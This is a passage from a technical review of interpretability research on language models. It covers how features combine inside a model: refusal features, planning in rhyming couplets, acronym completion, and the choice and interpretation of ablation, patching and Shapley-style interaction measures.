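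This measure relies heavily on features being active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that pairs with an extremely small V could still score high, so a high score is weak evidence that one feature drives the other. Lindsey and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from tests on 200 varied harmful prompts, where several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, whatever the kind of harm. If these features don't depend on any particular kind of harm, they are combining signals from different kinds.

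The general features for harmful requests are typically active when a user makes such a request to an assistant, so they might need both a conversation and some kind of harm to activate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate harms from ordinary text and that later training connects them. They found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on ordinary text, which supports this explanation.

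One of their refusal examples depends on a combination in a different way. The model declined to write an advertisement for using two cleaning products together, because the mixture is toxic, but would write one for either product alone. The refusal therefore depends on the combination, but these responses don't show which component detects it.

Harmful-request features often activate on the line break between the request and the reply, and they feed refusal features in deeper layers. The model therefore seems to combine much of this information before the final token position. It is unclear whether the model combines all of it into a single decision about refusing. The influential features fall loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests a process more complicated than a single yes-or-no test.

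### Combinations in the model's own neurons

All three cases depend on a cross-layer transcoder, which might find combinations that the model does not use. Studies of the model's own neurons avoid this risk.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines neurons involved in choosing a verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The verb must agree with "secretaries", although "cars" is closer. At the subject and the preposition after it, the important neurons are generally in middle layers and encode whether the noun is singular or plural. At the last noun before the verb, they are in very late layers and encode whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. The late neurons here seem to use what the model has already encoded about the subject's number to determine the verb's form.

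Some neurons respond to more than one property. One in layer 30 is sensitive to both grammatical form and language. Its activity is positive for the English pronoun "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. But its label is based on the texts that activate it most, and these are not enough to establish that it requires both properties.

A combination can also be spread over a group of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) splits MLP activity into groups of neurons that are active together. The features for the seven days of the week share a base of neurons, and each feature also includes some neurons of its own. The feature for "Sunday" is the sum of a general part and a specific part, so no single neuron has to join them. A model could represent "secretary of state in 1820" in a similar way, although the specific part would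 still have to depend on both the role and the date.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) gives a formal reason not to expect one neuron per combination. It treats each feature as a function of a few features from the previous layer. A layer computes in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to take part in several calculations. A search for a single neuron that joins role and date could therefore find nothing even if the layer joins them.

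### Combinations that come from the dictionary

Researchers can also mistakenly find a conjunction that exists only in the dictionary. In feature splitting, a dictionary learns several specialised units instead of one general unit. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary that has units for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" but none for punctuation in general. It distinguishes this from composition, in which a dictionary learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". In both cases, a researcher would see a unit that appears to require two properties.

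Ameisen and colleagues tested for splitting with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, as a general "say during" feature would have been, and features tended to become less general as the dictionary grew. The model was the same throughout, so the narrower features may be an artifact of dictionary size, though a larger dictionary might also pick up real distinctions that a smaller one missed.

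Splitting can leave gaps in the general features that remain. In absorption, a general unit stays inactive on cases that a more specific unit covers. For example, a unit for US cities may not activate for New York and Los Angeles because more specific units cover them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this lowers the training penalty whenever one feature is a special case of another.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a general feature and a special case have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the penalty is the sum of the units' activity. Two separate units reproduce an input that contains both features at a cost of 1 + 1 = 2. If the specific unit absorbs a share δ of the general direction, the copy is just as accurate but the cost falls to

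(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

With complete absorption, δ is 1, the penalty is √2 ≈ 1.41, and the general unit is inactive on that input. In the running example, a dictionary might have a "secretary of state" unit that is inactive when the year is around 1820 because another unit covers those years. Suppressing the general unit would not change the answer, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the role.

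Shi and colleagues describe a bias towards composite units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) links this bias to properties that often occur together, and cites evidence that a mixture of a few more basic units can often approximate a single unit. This suggests checking whether a composite unit contains anything its parts don't. If the direction of a "secretary of state in 1820" unit is nearly the sum of a role direction and a date direction, the unit may only combine the two. If it also contains something that points to Adams, and neither part does, the model has probably computed something new.

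Cross-layer transcoders have a further problem, which is that they can turn a calculation with several steps into a single step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small network whose workings are known. The network decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d, where each input is +1 or −1. According to the LessWrong post on the work, the researchers set the weights by hand. Four neurons in the first layer detect the possible differences:

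e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1), g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer then joins the results:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and i is 1. If only one pair differs, i is 0.

The trained transcoder reproduced every output with eight working features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four complete input combinations that make the answer "true" and wrote the final result directly. A graph built from this transcoder would show conjunctions of four inputs in one step, although the network combines the inputs in two steps.

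The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it increases only slightly when a feature that is already active writes to more layers. Under this penalty, four perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 2 rather than 4.

Readers of the post questioned how much this matters, since a one-layer network could also compute the function. One argued that the important test is whether the transcoder makes wrong predictions on new inputs, such as values between −1 and +1. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model reaches its answer, and that it can get this wrong even when its outputs match the model's.

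The evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits and the researchers could not check which kind of transcoder came closer to them. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while standard transcoders had similar numbers in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top logit came from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, but with standard transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across the layers.

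The lookup features for addition are less open to this doubt than most. A thresholded unit cannot compute a sum from digits without an intermediate step, and swapping two of these features changed the original model's answer as expected. The features could still compress several of the model's own steps into one. An early-layer feature labelled "secretary of state in 1820" would need more evidence, including tests on the original model that remove the role and the date separately and then together.

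## Output features and the choice of a word

No matter how a model combines the role, the country and the date, the result has to raise the score of one word above the rest. Many late features, called output features, raise a word's score directly. Researchers label an output feature that promotes the word X "say X".

### Recognising a feature by the words it promotes

How strongly a feature with direction d promotes word w depends on the dot product u(w) · d. The product does not change with the prompt, so researchers can compute it once for every token and list the highest and lowest scores. A feature with "Austin" at the top of its list might be a "say Austin" feature. Researchers can also check where the feature is active in text. A "say Austin" feature should be active just before the word, for example at "is", while a feature that detects Austin is active on the word itself.

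Ameisen and colleagues found output features mostly in late layers, input features for particular tokens mostly in early layers, and more abstract features in between. There are exceptions, such as first-layer features for the equals sign in arithmetic problems, which can directly promote simple numbers as the answer.

Researchers interpreted MLP layers this way before they had transcoders. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) expressed an MLP layer's output as a sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where m is a neuron's activity and v is the vector it writes. A neuron's score for a word is m × u(w) · v.

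Graduate students looked at the 30 top-scoring tokens for ten random neurons in each layer of two models and marked any pattern shared by at least four tokens. One neuron in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". The students matched 37% of the top tokens to a concept in GPT-2, and 55% in WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For random vectors, the figures were 16% and 23%, so people see some patterns by chance, but the students matched more than twice as many tokens for real neurons. The patterns appeared in every layer, so a feature that promotes a recognisable list of words is not necessarily an output feature, because its main effect may be on later features.

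Geva and colleagues also asked whether MLP layers choose a word by promoting it or by eliminating its rivals. In a larger GPT-2, they examined the ten strongest neurons in each layer on 2,000 texts. When a layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, these neurons each gave it a score of 1.3 on average. When a layer pushed the leading word down the ranking, they gave that word an average score of 0.1, so it fell because other words overtook it. Individual neurons did lower scores, some by several points. The evidence for promotion is weaker in WikiLM, where both averages were close to zero.

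### Texas and "say a capital"

In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin" features.

The Texas and "say a capital" features each raise the logit of "Austin" directly, as well as through "say Austin". Dallas features also feed Austin features without going through Texas, which could be a memorised association between the two cities. The model therefore adds separate contributions to the logit and also has features that combine the state with the request for a capital.

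The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

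The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, because the prompt doesn't mention California. In similar swaps, features for places outside the United States had to be injected more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a calculation about states. These tests don't show whether the "say Austin" feature needs both inputs, because suppressing either one would also weaken a feature that simply adds them.

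In Gemma 2 2B, Birardi and Paulo tried the swap on all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. It produced the new state's capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. Features chosen for their influence on the graph, without regard to their labels, succeeded in 4.2% of pairs.

The 72.8% is a best-case figure. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, searched for an effective strength and counted the best result. They also ran a search for the random features, so searching doesn't explain the gap. But some of the combinations amplify features for the new capital itself, which could produce its name without any intermediate step. Success also varied by subject, from 78% for naming a book's author from one of its characters to 19% for a painter's first name.

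### Assembling an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model completed the acronym with "DAG", which is one token plus a marker for capital letters. The completion had to have particular letters in particular positions.

"Digital" activates features that promote a D in the first position of the completion, "Analytics" features for an A in the second, and "Group" features for a G in the third. These feed a "say DAG" feature group, partly through a "say DA_" group. Each group also has a direct edge to the "DAG" logit. A feature for an initial D would raise the scores of many tokens, but the combined effect of the letter features would favour the token with all three letters even without "say DAG". Other features represent that the model is writing an acronym that already begins with N.

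When the researchers reversed the activity of each word's features, the features for that word's initial weakened. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "Say DA_". "National" had little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect it mainly affects attention, which they held fixed.

The "say DA_" and "say DAG" features and those for the second letter all lie in layer 13 or later, so the model assembles this acronym in roughly the last third of its layers. The cross-layer transcoder probably isn't the cause of this late position, since it is biased towards early layers.

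### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Like the presidential prompt, this task has three constraints: the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. They changed each one separately by replacing a group of features with the corresponding group from another prompt.

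| Constraint changed | Where the replaced features were | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: opposite to synonym | Middle layers, final position | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand: "small" to "hot" | Early layers, at the word "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, final position | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

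The replacement features for the operation and the operand came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. The model therefore seems to do much of this computation with features that are not tied to one language.

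The prompt's language affects which word the model chooses. "Say large" features promote words for "large" in several languages, and language features help determine which of these words the model outputs. English is the default in this circuit. The "say large" features tend to have stronger direct effects on English words, and English quotation-mark features suppress features that would otherwise lower the score of the English word "large".

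How the model combines the operation with the operand is less clear. The antonym features seem to act on the "large" features by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show. Swapping opposite for synonym also took an unusually strong intervention. The synonym features changed the answer only when raised to about four times their normal activity, and the researchers used six times. The swaps show that the three constraints can be changed separately, but they are weaker evidence of how strongly each one normally affects the answer.

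### Two paths to "basketball"

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" (65% probability). The words "plays" and "sport" activate "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. In a separate path, features for Michael Jordan activate basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

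Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the logit of "basketball" but affected the other group much less. The two paths are therefore largely separate until they contribute to the answer. This is close to the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, which has separate relation heads and subject heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same two kinds of path when asked which sport Jordan plays.

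The negative effect on "football" is harder to reconcile with Oskin's results on ordinary text, where no component specifically lowered the losing word's logit. Oskin did not use transcoder features, so the difference may come from the units studied as well as the prompt. The Jordan group is also loose, with features for other celebrities and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

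### Rhyme and planning ahead

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end with the right sound. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to combine these constraints at the last word, where features for rhyme and meaning would together favour one candidate. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

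The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for the candidates "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later fed "say rabbit" features at the position just before the last word. The "rabbit" features appear to represent the word itself, while the "say rabbit" features promote it as the next token.

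Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature, at one position at a time, changed the last word only when done at the line break. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features fed into features for comparisons, which promoted "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a line suited to "habit" instead.

In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This measures how readily the model writes towards a word it has been given, but gives little evidence of how often it plans one on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

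### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later one.

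Their simplest test requires a model to look only one word ahead. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after the article is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and they fed into features that promote "an". Removing features for the planned word made correct answers less likely, and amplifying them fivefold helped models that had failed. The effects were much smaller when the researchers blocked changes in other features, so the planned word influences the article largely through intermediate features.

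Hanna and Ameisen's results for couplets were more limited, confirming forward planning but showing little sign of backward planning. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest. However, the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the words of the original line did.

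The graphs for the larger Qwen3 models suggest why. Near the end of the second line, features for the approaching line ending cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound. The models therefore seem to combine meaning and rhyme mostly near the last word, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to do. In a small minority of couplets, a feature such as "say night" was active a few words early and could help set up a phrase such as "in the night".

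Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use information at the line break to choose a rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. The effect was strongest at layer 33, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of it. The same replacement had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including Llama-3.1-70B, and these models still relied on the last word of the first line. A simple classifier could nevertheless identify the rhyme at the line break in the largest models of all three families, so a model can hold this information there without using it. Size alone does not explain which models use it.

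Experiments on much smaller models show that an output feature behaves differently from a plan. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected features, chosen by the words they promote, into four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, injecting them at the line break made the chosen word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of that line did not switch to the injected sound.

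Features chosen this way might miss a plan stored in another form, so Jacopin also replaced the entire vector at the line break in every layer with the corresponding vector from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies and does not claim to have refuted it.

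Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which studies 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's states on lines with two different rhymes and added it to the model's state at either the last word of the first line or the line break. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed, and it also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

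The intervention works at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme, so it may simply change the rhyme the model has to match. The ending would then change even if the model had not yet chosen a word. Maar and colleagues have better evidence of preparation from a test that removes the first line and the last word of the second. The models still restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that some of the preparation happens in the words before the ending. The test does not settle whether that preparation involves a particular word, as it did with "rabbit".

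### Features that lower the likely word

Lindsey and colleagues often found late features that are active just before a particular word but strongly lower its logit. One such feature makes "Austin" less likely on the Dallas prompt. Another lowers the logit of "rabbit" in the couplet, although it raises the logits of the word fragments "ra" and "bit".

A researcher who checked only where the first of these is active could easily label it "say Austin". Birardi and Paulo's rule for finding "say X" features could lead to the same mistake, because it relies on where a feature is active and how late its layer is. A researcher can tell the difference by checking the feature's effect on the logits.

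Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of their exact role, why they are so common and why they are prominent only in late layers. An example with invented numbers shows how making the right answer less likely could be useful. Suppose that "Austin" is the next word in 95% of similar texts and that its logit is 5 higher than that of the only alternative. The model gives "Austin" a probability of 99.3%. If a feature lowers the logit of "Austin" by 2, the probability falls to 95.3%, close to the true rate. The average training loss falls from about 0.26 to 0.20, because the model is penalized less when the other word is correct.

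Another possibility is that the "rabbit" feature shifts probability between different ways of dividing the word into tokens, since it raises "ra" and "bit" while lowering "rabbit". That would not obviously explain the "Austin" feature.

A third possibility is that the transcoder learned these features to correct for other features that promote a word too strongly. But Lindsey and colleagues point to related findings in models' own neurons, so the transcoder is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The confidence neurons that Baroni and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Medium may be a separate mechanism, since they do not single out one word.

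Removing the features from the original model could help distinguish these explanations. If the features regulate confidence, removing them should make the model overconfident on many prompts. If the "rabbit" feature handles tokenisation, removing it should shift probability to "rabbit", mainly from "ra".

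## Testing joint effects by intervention

An attribution graph may suggest that the role, the country and the date all contribute to a "say Obama" feature, but it doesn't show how the model would answer without one of them. To find out, researchers change part of the original model's activity and let the rest run. The result depends heavily on what they replace the original activity with.

### Choosing a replacement value

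Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This suits transcoder features, which are inactive on most inputs. It is less suitable for an attention head that always produces some output, because the later layers were trained with that output present. Removing it can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the prompt.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts, which removes only the part that varies between prompts. That average may be a value that no single prompt produces. Resampled ablation copies the component's output from another prompt, as activation patching does. The copied value is realistic, but it also brings in information about the other prompt. For example, copying a date component's output from the 2004 prompt removes support for Obama and adds support for Bush, so the change in the answer combines both effects.

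Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a single scale. They compare a neuron's activity on two prompts with opposite answers. If m is the midpoint of the two activities and Δ is the second minus the first, then setting the neuron to v on the first prompt gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The neuron's normal activity has a dose of +1, its activity on the other prompt has a dose of −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither answer, has a dose of 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activity is 6 on the 2014 prompt and 2 on the 2004 prompt:

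| Intervention on the 2014 prompt | New activity | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Mean ablation, if the average is 5 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Resampling from the 2004 prompt | 2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |
| Reversal of the original activity | −6 | −5 |

Here, zero ablation pushes the neuron well past its value for 2004, so it does more than remove the date. If the two activities were 6 and 5, the dose would be −11. Researchers who apply zero or mean ablation to a set of prompts therefore give each prompt a different dose without choosing it.

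Ameisen and colleagues often reverse a feature's activity because setting it to zero changes the output too little. A transcoder feature never has negative activity in a normal run, so a reversed feature writes something it would never write without the intervention. A large effect from reversal therefore shows that later components respond to the feature's direction, but not that the answer depended on the feature at its normal strength.

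Swapping feature groups between prompts tests a more specific prediction. When California features replace Texas features and the model answers "Sacramento", general damage to the model probably isn't the cause, because it would rarely produce that word. A successful swap shows that the new group can redirect the answer, but not that the model needs every feature in the original group.

### Constrained patching and guaranteed agreement

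Cross-layer features are awkward to change because each one writes to several layers. Adding a feature's output at every one of those layers during a run could count its effect twice. For example, adding the output at layer 2 might already change what the MLP at layer 3 computes, and the feature's output to layer 3 might represent that same change.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, such as 1 to 5, and calculate how the changed feature would alter each MLP output in that range if everything else stayed the same. They then fix the MLP outputs at these values and let the MLP layers after the range respond. Attention weights stay at their original values throughout.

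A change therefore cannot have knock-on effects inside the range. A feature in layer 3 may receive less input, but the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 override at least part of what would follow. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act on "DAG" mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond, so suppressing them should have less effect as the range extends over those groups. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range. It includes the knock-on effects, but errors build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the model's state.

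Constrained patching also guarantees some agreement with the graph. With attention frozen, suppressing feature A changes feature B's input through the same fixed weight that determines the edge between them, so B must respond roughly as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues call this nearly forced, and it is certain if the range ends at the layer B reads from.

If the graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, the informative results of intervening on A are therefore the changes in C and the word. On the presidential prompt, if suppressing a date feature weakened a "say Obama" feature that it feeds directly, that would be almost no evidence for the graph. A fall in the "Obama" logit that depended on "say Obama" would be much better evidence. Even this evidence is somewhat biased in the graph's favour, because the researchers usually try several ranges and report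 the one with the largest effect.

### Measuring an interaction

Testing whether two groups of components work together takes four runs. Let f be a measure of the output, such as the logit of "Obama" minus the logit of "Bush". Write f(both) for its value with both groups intact, f(first) and f(second) for its values with only one intact, and f(neither) for its value with both removed. The interaction is

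f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

The interaction between two groups of features is the first group's effect on the measured quantity f when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. A value of zero suggests that the groups contribute separately. A positive value means that each group raises f more when the other is present, as two inputs to a conjunction feature would. A negative value means that each raises f less when the other is present, which often indicates that they are redundant.

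The sign alone is not enough to identify a conjunction. With two inputs of 1, a pooling unit with a threshold of 0.5 and a conjunction unit with a threshold of 1.5 have interactions of

1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 and 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5

The four separate values distinguish the two units, but the interaction does not.

A positive interaction can also come from a chain in which one component feeds another. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured interactions in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Previous researchers had identified heads that detect the repeated name and later heads that use this information to favour the other name. All 36 pairs of an earlier and a later head interacted positively, by up to 0.5 logits. To test for a conjunction of role and date,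 researchers should therefore choose two groups that don't feed each other.

Sets of heads can also interact strongly. Removing the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task lowered the difference between the two names' logits by 4.75, and removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction is 4.75 + 1.44 − 3.68 ≈ 2.5. The other heads push the output towards the correct name when the circuit is present and towards the wrong name when it is absent, which is quite different from detecting a combination.

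Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that ordinary activation patching contains an interaction. Researchers can copy a component's state from a changed prompt into the original run, or from the original prompt into the changed run. The two effects differ by exactly the interaction between that component and the rest of the model. For one head that copies the right name, the effect was 0.29 in the first direction and 2.58 in the second. The head ranked 12th by one measure and first by the other.

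The difference between the two directions was small when the prompts were very similar. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. For the task with names in GPT-2 Medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15. The interaction is zero if the rest of the model responds linearly between the two states, and even a curved response is almost linear over a short distance. A near-zero interaction between the 2014 and 2004 prompts would therefore be weak evidence that the model always adds the role and the date separately.

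### The choice of scale

Suppose that two constraints each add 2 logits to "Obama", and that the only rival has a logit of 0. The contributions are perfectly additive, so the interaction in logits is zero. The interaction in probability depends on where "Obama" starts:

| Starting logit | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
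| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

In the first row, one constraint already makes the answer likely, so the second can add little probability. In the second row, "Obama" starts with such a low probability that the first constraint hardly changes it. The same mechanism therefore looks like redundancy in the first row and like a conjunction in the second. Using log probability gives a third result, an interaction of −0.46 in both rows.

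The difference between two candidates' logits is the best scale for testing whether contributions add, because the model's final step sums contributions to the logits. This scale is still imperfect, because rescaling the final vector can create an interaction between otherwise unrelated components. Keeping the rescaling factor fixed removes this source of interaction.

### Why attribution shares and ablations disagree

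The unit in the earlier example has a threshold of 1.5 and two inputs of 1. Each input supplies half of the total, so an attribution graph gives each a share of 50%. Removing either input alone leaves a total of 1, which is below the threshold, so each ablation removes 100% of the unit's activity. The two effects add up to 200%.

The opposite happens in a unit whose output levels off at 1, such as min(1, x₁ + x₂). The inputs still have equal shares, but removing either one has no effect because the other alone brings the output to 1, so the ablation effects add up to zero. The shares describe where the unit's input came from in one run. To understand how the inputs combine, researchers also need the ablations, which show how the output would change without one source.

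*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) formalizes this problem with three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an adder sums them. Starting from an intact model and removing one input at a time reveals all the inputs to an AND gate but misses redundant inputs to an OR gate. Starting with everything removed and restoring one input at a time does the reverse. Both procedures reveal the inputs to an adder.

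Most methods for finding circuits remove components from an intact model, so they tend to miss redundant ones. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) both removes components and restores them to tell the three gates apart. For the presidential prompt, this would mean removing the role, the country and the date one at a time, then removing all three and restoring each separately.

### Interactions among several groups

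With three constraints there are eight combinations to test. A common way to summarise them is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It is the average amount that a group adds to the output over every order in which researchers could restore the groups. For n groups, the Shapley value of group i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of groups that excludes i, and |S| is the number of groups in the set.

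Suppose that the country alone adds 2 logits to "Obama", while the role and the date add 4 only when both are present. With all three present, the total is 6:

| Constraint | Shapley value | Logits lost when removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 2 | 4 |
| Date | 2 | 4 |
| Country | 2 | 2 |

In half of the orders, the date comes before the role, so restoring the role adds 4. In the other half, restoring the role adds nothing, so its average is 2. The Shapley values add up to the correct total, whereas the ablation losses add up to 10. However, all three Shapley values are the same, even though only two of the constraints work together.

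Separate interaction terms reveal the difference. The interaction between role and date is 4, and those for the other two pairs are zero. The three-way interaction is the value with all three groups, minus the values for the pairs, plus the values for the single groups, minus the value for none:

6 − (4 + 2 + 2) + (0 + 0 + 2) − 0 = 0

So this invented model joins the role with the date and adds the country separately.

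Calculating Shapley values exactly for n groups takes 2ⁿ runs per prompt, which is 1,024 runs for ten groups and over a million for twenty. Researchers can estimate the values by sampling some of the orderings of the groups. They can also measure only pairwise effects, which takes 211 runs for twenty groups but misses any effect that depends on three or more groups.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reduce the computation needed by asking only which components become more important when a chosen set is removed. They measure the effect of ablating each candidate component with the set present and with it absent. They prove that the difference between these two effects is exactly the sum of all interactions between the candidate and the removed set, including those that involve many components.

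The method takes two shared runs and two more for each candidate. With three heads removed from GPT-2 Small, testing the other 141 heads takes 284 runs. The result is only a total, so it doesn't show which members of the removed set interact with the candidate, and positive and negative terms can cancel. Researchers also have to choose the set in advance. Gong and colleagues contrast their approach with Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that averages a neuron's effect over many combinations instead of measuring it for one particular removal.

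### Compensation by other components

Ablation can underestimate a component's importance because the rest of the model partly makes up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023), which gave this phenomenon its name, reports that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another layer to compensate, and that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely word. Rushing and Nanda studied the effect more systematically in 2024. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation, and attributed it partly to normalisation and partly to neurons that oppose an earlier head.

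In the task with two names, three heads in GPT-2 Small copy the correct name directly. Gong and colleagues found that removing all three lowered that name's lead only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the interaction between them is negative.

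These backups were hard to find by examining only the intact model. The best method of that kind scored 0.665 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Keeping normalisation fixed raised that score to 0.983, so rescaling did not create the backup signal.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that when a component fails, much of the compensation comes from connections that are always active, rather than from "backup" components that start working only after the failure. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. Other units, which the researchers call counterweights, opposed the answer in normal runs, and their opposition weakened as the core's signal weakened.

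Within the normal range of doses, a unit's contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ

Here b is a constant and γ measures how strongly the unit depends on the core. For a counterweight, γ is negative. Suppose the core adds 4 logits and a counterweight subtracts 1. If removing the core also stops the counterweight from subtracting its logit, the net loss is 3 instead of 4. This smaller loss looks like repair, although no new component has become active.

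Of 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, whereas a component that switched on only after a loss would have stayed flat before rising. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response that the researchers checked. These results are good evidence for standing opposition in newer models, but only on one task. The researchers also chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not apply elsewhere.

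*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives evidence that both kinds of compensation can occur together. In Pythia-410M, removing ten retrieval heads one at a time increased the net response of backup heads, while the activity of heads that suppress copied words fell almost to zero. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so at least some of the effect must have reached them indirectly.

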